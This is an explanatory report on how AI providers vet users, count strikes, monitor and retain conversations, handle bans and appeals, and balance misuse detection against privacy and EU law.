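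Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks. A small testing firm that lacks an industry accreditation or similar proof can still apply for Red Team Access. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent client work. A misuser can't produce all of that quickly, so a ban from this tier is much harder to get around than a ban from an ordinary account.

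OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, grew out of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work. Businesses can also apply for Daybreak Red, which covers authorised attacks. The verification company Persona runs a "Know Your Business" check on organisations, and OpenAI then reviews whether they are suitable. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell their access or pass it on to customers.

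Both companies also try to stop outsiders from taking over an approved account. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key whose secret can't be copied to another device. Anthropic's Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived API keys on 15 December 2026. The French-speaking hacktivist described earlier had stolen credentials of this kind from other customers. These measures make theft harder, but an approved user can still lend someone a key.

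Vetting can limit decomposition even when the provider can't detect it. In the quiz-show example, blocking all questions about the shelf stopped the contestant every time but also turned away ten fans, the fewest of any policy that always stopped her. If the provider instead answers those questions only for verified users, and eight of the ten fans verify, it turns away two fans and still stops her every time, unless she verifies too. If she does, and each person can verify only one account, all her shelf questions have to come from that account, under her name.

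Vetting works only for functions that ordinary users seldom need. Anthropic leaves code review and patching of known flaws open to everyone, and OpenAI does the same with similar work. A misuser who can build an attack from ordinary programming questions doesn't need the restricted tiers. Vetting also makes a mistake more serious, because a misuser who gets through receives more help than an ordinary account would give them.

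### Counting strikes without names

Identity checks let a provider connect a named person to everything they ask. Anonymous credentials are an attempt to enforce bans without that connection. They let a user prove something about themselves, such as having fewer than three strikes, without revealing who they are.

An early scheme called BLAC, from 2010, had users prove that they had not written any of the posts on a list of banned ones. Later versions let them prove that the flags on their posts added up to less than a limit. But the user's computer had to work through the entire list each time. Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, keep the record on the user's own device instead. Their examples are Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. For an AI service with a three-strike rule, the scheme could work like this:

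1. An issuer checks the person and lets them register one record with no strikes. The record stays on the user's device. The service stores only a commitment, a string that fixes the record's contents without revealing them.
2. With each request, the device creates a random ticket, adds it to a list in the record, and gives it to the service.
3. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. The statement is that the record is genuine, has fewer than three strikes and includes the new ticket. A one-time serial number prevents the user from going back to an older record with fewer strikes.
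4. The service keeps the ticket with the request. If it later finds a violation, it posts the ticket on a bulletin board with an instruction to add a strike.
5. The device looks up its tickets on the board and applies any instructions it finds. It can't skip one, because its next proof must show that it has recently checked the whole list.
6. After the third strike, the device can't produce a valid proof, so the service turns the user away without learning who they are.

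On a desktop computer, checking one ticket and proving good standing took the user about 0.7 to 1.1 seconds, depending on the setup. The server verified the proof in about three milliseconds and could handle 268 requests a second. That is fast enough for a forum, but a large AI service would need many such servers. The code released with *zk-promises* (2025) comes with a warning that it is only for performance testing and is full of security holes.

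Tickets expire, perhaps after a day, so that users don't have to keep them forever. A provider that discovered a violation a week later could no longer issue a strike. A longer expiry period would give the provider more time, but the user's device would hold a longer list of the user's actions, which anyone who seized the device could read.

The scheme can't stop a banned user from registering a second record. Shih and colleagues suggest a strong identity check at sign-up that can't be linked to the user's later actions. *Zero-knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* describes a related system, zk-creds, that builds anonymous credentials from existing government documents. The alternative is to make new records less useful. In an example from *zk-promises*, users with little reputation can make one edit a day, and users with more can make ten. If new records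 were similarly limited to one answer a day, a misuser who needs 40 answers from them would need one record for 40 days or 40 records for one day.

The anonymity makes decomposition much harder to catch, because the service can't tell which requests came from the same person and so can't read them together. Because the record can hold more than a number, a service could in principle use it for a checklist like Magnet's, with the device proving that the user has not collected every component of a dangerous task. Shih and colleagues didn't test this. The checklist would also show misusers which components the service was watching for, since they can read their own records.

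The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes described above instead attach approval to a known person or organisation. An AI service would also have to separate billing from requests, because a card payment identifies the customer. Users would have to hide their network addresses too.

Anonymous strike counts may be easier to use for a narrower purpose. *Troll Patrol* (2026) describes a system for reporting internet censorship anonymously. Each user must prove that their hidden count of false reports is below a limit, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software. Users who exceed the limit lose only the ability to report. An AI service could reserve anonymous strike counts for spam or open abuse, where one request is enough to show the violation.

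### People the checks exclude, and people who get round them

Document checks exclude some honest people. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject expired documents, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs, so a refugee or someone waiting for a replacement passport may have nothing acceptable. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company can't make exceptions. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that Anthropic also considers whether an organisation's environment creates a risk that someone could divert the organisation's access or force it to share that access. An honest security team may be unable to change its environment.

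People who fail these checks can usually keep their ordinary access, so the harm is smaller than it would be if every user had to verify. The harm falls mostly on people who have a real need for the restricted functions, and OpenAI's errors have added to it. The company removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after a technical mistake and told them to reapply. One wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, that they had held approval for more than a month but the new check found them ineligible. By this user's account, support staff confirmed the original error but couldn't restore the approval.

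Misusers can use other people's identities. A live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but it doesn't stop someone from willingly passing the check and then handing over the account. If each person can verify only once, ten accounts require ten accomplices, any of whom might expose the scheme. Finding them is harder than getting ten phone numbers, though perhaps not for an organised group. The operator who gave life scientists covert access to Claude was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks of a ban. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that an authority must discover and revoke lost or stolen identities, which is hard when their owners don't know anyone is using them.

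A banned user can also go to another provider. Companies sometimes warn each other about particular operators, but a shared list of banned people would seriously harm anyone listed by mistake. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) describes a way to block users across several platforms without linking their identities. Providers would still have to agree to honour each other's bans.

No such agreement could cover models that people download and run themselves. On the biology questions described earlier, GPT-5 added nothing for a misuser who already had the downloadable model Qwen3-235B. For that person, a ban from GPT-5 would be no penalty, whatever a new account cost. More generally, people won't pay more to return to a service than its advantage over the next best option is worth to them. If the guarded model saves a misuser $300 of work compared with a free one, raising the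 cost of return from $300 to $5,000 would not deter them any further.

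## Data retention, privacy and wrongful bans

A provider can add up evidence within one conversation using only the text the model is already reading. To count across conversations or accounts, it must keep some record of requests it has already answered, nearly all of which come from people who have done nothing wrong. The monitors described earlier differ widely in what they keep.

| What the provider keeps | What software reads or connects | Whose requests leave a trace | What a reviewer can check later |
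|---|---|---|---|
| A number of strikes | Each request once | Users with strikes | Nothing |
| Each account's 30 most suspicious prompts | Those prompts together | Every user | Those prompts |
| Each account's full history | Any of its conversations | Every user | Everything |
| Vectors of all requests | Requests from different accounts | Every user | Nothing, unless the provider also keeps the text |

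A buffer of 30 prompts holds every prompt, however harmless, from anyone who has sent 30 or fewer. Storing prompts as vectors instead of text can still reveal what users asked about. People can't read a vector directly, but it has to preserve much of a request's meaning so that software can find related requests. Someone with the same embedding model could compare a stored vector with the vectors of sample questions about an illness and make a fair guess at whether the user had asked about it.

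### How long providers keep conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI keep a consumer's ordinary chats until the user deletes them. The periods in the table come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Covered Models*, and from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its pages on temporary chats and the API. Both make exceptions for legal duties and security or misuse.

| Provider | What it keeps | For how long |
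|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deleted consumer chats | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Anthropic | Consumer chats flagged as violations | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | Classifier scores for those flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic | Business use of its most capable models | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI | Deleted ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| OpenAI | Temporary ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days |
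| OpenAI | API logs for abuse monitoring | Up to 30 days by default |

Under its consumer rules, Anthropic keeps deleted chats longer if they have been flagged. Harmless-looking fragments are therefore erased sooner, so the archive misses the same fragments that a strike count misses. If someone asked for one fragment a week and deleted each chat, the provider would have only the latest four or five at any time. A summary or checklist made before the deletion could fill the gap, if the provider kept it. If the user agrees, Anthropic may also keep de-identified chats for up to five years to train models, but these don't help in judging an account because they aren't linked to one.

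Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider discards the text as soon as it has answered. OpenAI says its older safety systems for these customers assess each interaction individually. Such a system can still count flags, but it can't compare today's requests with last week's.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the change with the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, which a monitor would recognise only if it saw many of them together. The change affected only organisations with zero-retention arrangements, since Anthropic already kept everyone else's text.

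Many of those organisations objected. In September Anthropic offered eligible customers a temporary exemption, but 30-day retention is still the default, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change by treating it as a reversal.

OpenAI's agreements have exceptions too. After written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. It may then keep that customer's text in encrypted logs that its staff do not read unless the law requires them to. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep any content its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

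### How Clio hides individuals

Anthropic built Clio to learn from millions of conversations without having staff read them. As described in 2024, *Clio* works in five steps:

1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns one attribute, usually the topic, into a vector and groups similar conversations.
3. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
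4. Software arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by, for example, how often classifiers flagged each group.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, software also discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes summaries that still contain private information. Anthropic counts even facts about a village of 100 people as private. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to run Clio routinely.

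Besides the spam network mentioned earlier, Clio exposed many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic says that it generally doesn't close an account for a single violation of its rule on explicit content, but that it removed these because they were coordinated. It also found accounts reselling access to Claude.

The privacy safeguards used for research would make it harder to find and ban misusers. Suppose Clio discarded groups with fewer than 50 accounts (an invented threshold). This would protect the users in a small village, but it would also hide a misuser with three accounts. A network of 200 accounts would stay visible, but Anthropic couldn't ban any of them without knowing which they were. For safety work, Anthropic therefore runs a different version without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and staff can trace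 the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this version to users. Because accounts aren't anonymous in this version, Anthropic protects users by limiting which employees can see the results.

Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. Researchers had a model rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then looked for groups of conversations where the ratings and the classifiers' flags disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé and programmers with questions about security. They had also wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed how much damage a monster could do, so someone who runs a weekly game could accumulate false flags.

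Anthropic treated the model's ratings as correct in this comparison, so some of the disagreements may have been the model's errors. It also says it does not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio group.

### What researchers have learned since

Anthropic has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and in 2026 let outside teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR use it. Each of the three teams studied about 250,000 conversations and saw only grouped results. Some groups of conversations showed people breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic passes such findings to its enforcement team in aggregate form, so this kind of research can prompt a safety investigation even though the results don't name anyone.

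Imperial College London audited the data before Anthropic shared it, and its testers could not identify any user. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, had meanwhile simulated an attack on a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. The attacker was an outsider who could add conversations to the data and already knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. In the best case for the attacker, the published summaries revealed the target's illness in 65% of chats, and the attacker's confident answers were almost always right.

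The medical chats were synthetic, and fewer of them were vulnerable when the dataset was larger. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was working on better filters. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the later audit did not rule out their attack, because it did not cover the possibility that an outside researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, could plant conversations.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simpler failure that involves no attacker. Mehta hid unique strings in synthetic conversations and checked whether they appeared in summaries that quoted from the text. They did for 50 of 52 groups of conversations. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting anything that looked like personal data reduced the leaks to zero. Anthropic switches off some safeguards for safety work, including the minimum group size, so limits on staff access have to make up for it.

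*Urania* (2025) describes a summarising system with a mathematical guarantee, differential privacy. If such a system protects whole accounts, then for any result it might publish,

*P*(result with your account) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(result without your account),

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose ε is 1, and a report warns of a certain misuse with 90% probability when one misuser's account is in the data. It must then give the same warning with at least 33% probability when that account is absent (0.9 divided by *e*), so the warning is poor evidence against anyone.

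The guarantee weakens as more accounts act together. The minimum chance of a false warning is about 4.5% for a misuser with three accounts and 0.004% for one with ten. A report that protects every individual can still reveal a large campaign, but it can't supply the evidence for banning a particular account, because the guarantee is meant to prevent such conclusions about individual accounts.

### Limits in EU law

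The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Preventing abuse can be a legitimate purpose. But the regulation sets no fixed retention period, such as 30 days or two years, and a provider can always argue that a patient attacker might take longer. A regulator might reasonably ask how many cases keeping data for a second year has helped to solve.

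The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, politics and sexuality, and a company's legitimate interest is not enough by itself to justify processing such data. People tell chatbots about all of these subjects. It is unsettled how a provider should apply the stricter rule to a log in which any sentence might mention an illness, especially if a monitor has to scan the whole log to detect it.

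The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for instance where a contract makes the decision necessary, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Two things are unclear for chatbots:

- Losing a free account may not count as a significant effect, but losing the account that a freelancer uses to earn a living might.
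- A reviewer who approves every flag within seconds is arguably not making a decision at all. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A suspicion score that reviewers nearly always follow looks similar, though in that case one company produced the score and another used it.

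The EU's Digital Services Act has rules that fit strike counts more closely. Before an online platform suspends someone for frequently posting plainly illegal content, it must warn them and consider how many illegal items they posted, what share of their posts these were, how serious the items were and, where possible, what the person intended. These rules would prevent a platform from relying on a count that ignores how much someone uses the service.

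However, the act was written mainly for services that publish or host what users post, and a private chat is not published. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the act's scope. A user might have these protections for a page they share publicly but not for the conversation that produced it.

### Why reversed bans don't measure wrongful ones

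Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and reversals. The table combines its *Platform Security* (2025) with later figures for both halves of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
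| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, to about 63,000 a day, and reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either change alongside the figures. The higher reversal rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, became more willing to correct them, or received appeals from a different kind of user.

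Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans, because the totals leave out innocent people who never appeal and those whose appeals fail. The published figures are consistent with very different rates. If half of the users wrongly banned in the first half of 2026 appealed and all of those appeals succeeded, the 42,000 reversals would imply 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of the total. If only a tenth appealed and a quarter of those appeals succeeded, the same reversals would imply 1.68 million wrongful bans, or 15%.

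Bans on disposable accounts can also make the error rate look smaller. A spammer who loses 1,000 such accounts probably appeals none of the bans, but each one adds to the total. If a million bans include 990,000 on disposable accounts and 10,000 on ordinary individuals, 2,000 of them innocent, the error rate is 0.2% per ban, even though a fifth of the individuals were wrongly banned. Anthropic's totals also combine violations of its usage rules with other grounds for a ban, such as opening an account in an unsupported country, so they don't measure how well its strike rules work.

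Anthropic warns that it is answering appeals more slowly than usual, so some reversals from one half-year may appear in the next half-year's figures.

A provider could get a much better estimate of its wrongful ban rate by having people review a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone appealed. With 1,000 cases and an error rate near 2%, the estimate would be accurate to about one percentage point either way. At ten minutes a case, the review would take 167 hours. The provider would need separate samples for long-standing and new accounts, because otherwise disposable accounts would make up most of the sample. Reviewers would also have to judge each case without seeing the original verdict, and some cases would still be doubtful.

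### The case for wide monitoring

Some of the most serious misuse is spread across requests that would not individually justify a block. A provider that refuses on principle to connect requests is choosing to miss this misuse, and the victims of a break-in or a weapon never agreed to that risk. Anthropic adds that criminals sometimes use stolen business credentials, which is hard to notice without watching for abnormal behaviour, so monitoring also protects the customers whose text the provider keeps.

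Wider monitoring may also let a provider give fuller answers. Glukhov and colleagues' bound on leaked information implies that a service that can link requests needs to withhold less from each answer, which would help biologists and security researchers most.

A longer history can also clear someone. A question about malware looks less alarming when it follows six months of patching a hospital's computers, but a banned user can't point to that work if the provider has deleted the conversations.

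Supporters can also fairly say that a program scanning text is less intrusive than a person reading it. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers open conversations in the business data it keeps for 30 days, for reasons such as an automated flag. It records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

### The civil-liberties case

Opponents object to the collection itself, even if no one reads the conversations. A provider that keeps every conversation to find a few criminals also creates a record of millions of people's illnesses, debts, quarrels and half-formed ideas. Even if the provider promises to use that record only for safety, a thief, a court or a future owner of the company could use it for something else.

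In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to erase, although those users were not accused of anything (Gross, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's listed exceptions to deletion within 30 days still include legal requirements.

Anthropic has received few government demands for user data so far. In the second half of 2025, it received two demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data in both cases. It also received 20 demands for other records and provided data in seven cases. Demands could increase as people confide more in chatbots and as police learn what providers keep.

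Monitoring can harm people who are never banned or even flagged, because those who expect someone to read their questions later may stop asking them. A virologist might avoid a legitimate question because the whole laboratory could lose access after a false flag. A journalist might not upload a leaked document because a log of it could help identify the source. A patient who has taken two drugs might not ask whether the combination is dangerous, and could die as a result.

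The size of this effect is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record. Not everyone holds back. Gross, who used to audit online platforms for compliance with European law, knows what the privacy policies allow and still tells Claude things that Gross would not say aloud. The people most likely to hold back are probably those with the most to lose from exposure, and their absence would barely show in a provider's usage statistics.

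Strike systems also concentrate power in one company, which writes the rules, keeps the thresholds secret, reads the evidence and decides appeals. A user banned because of a wrong inference from six months of private chats may never learn what the inference was.

The people whom wide monitoring is meant to catch have the best chance of avoiding it, while everyone else's conversations stay in the archive. Sun and colleagues prove that no amount of stored text can identify a misuser whose accounts can't be told apart from unrelated users' accounts. A careful group can also download a model and use it without leaving a log.

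The argument for keeping everything is weakest on this last point. The benefit is much more plausible when the provider already has a reliable way to link conversations, such as a single account or a stolen key, and when the possible harm is grave. That favours keeping text from the most capable models for a few weeks over keeping all text from every model for years. Anthropic's 30-day rule for businesses roughly matches the first approach. Its two-year period for flagged consumer chats needs more justification, given how many flags are false.

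### Designs between the extremes

Keeping data for a short time limits what a thief or a court can get, but it also lets people avoid detection by spreading their misuse over a longer period. A 30-day window is suited to detecting automated attacks that make thousands of requests in days, but it is much less useful against a person who asks one careful question every two weeks.

A provider can get around this by deleting the text and keeping scores. Anthropic keeps classifier scores for seven years, up to five years longer than the text. But nobody can check a score once the text is gone, which is also true of OpenAI's tally for zero-retention customers. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether an old score still counts towards a penalty. It would be fairer to let unconfirmed scores expire with the text and to keep only violations that a reviewer has confirmed, each with a sentence of explanation.

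Both companies now offer or are introducing systems for businesses that move the text out of the provider's reach. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which checks across related interactions, also sends OpenAI a limited alert that the company can use to decide on penalties. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers, and OpenAI's developer guide now lists it as an option.

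These designs work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key, because the customer wants to catch them too. They are weaker if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A customer that investigates its own flags can ignore them, and one that gets a penalty from OpenAI can decide which evidence to share in an appeal. Separate storage also makes it harder to compare customers. An operation with accounts in 16 organisations, like the malware campaign against Iranians, would leave a small part of the evidence in each.

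Human review before a ban would prevent many mistakes, but providers can't afford it for every account. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 would have taken 1.9 million hours, or about 2,100 people working full time. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 74 people. A sensible policy would ban obvious spam accounts automatically and review them only on appeal, but require human review before banning an account that is old, paid for, or full of someone's work. If the danger is urgent, the provider can suspend the account during the review.

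Notice and appeal have much smaller drawbacks, and some of what they require already exists. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, and those on individual plans can usually export their data, though it may restrict what they can take depending on the violation. But an appeal is little use if the user doesn't know what to respond to. A provider could name the rule and the date of the conversation without revealing its thresholds or how it connected the evidence. It would also have to do this at the first strike, while the text still exists. If a user first hears of a strike when the third one closes the account, it may be too late for anyone to check the first two.
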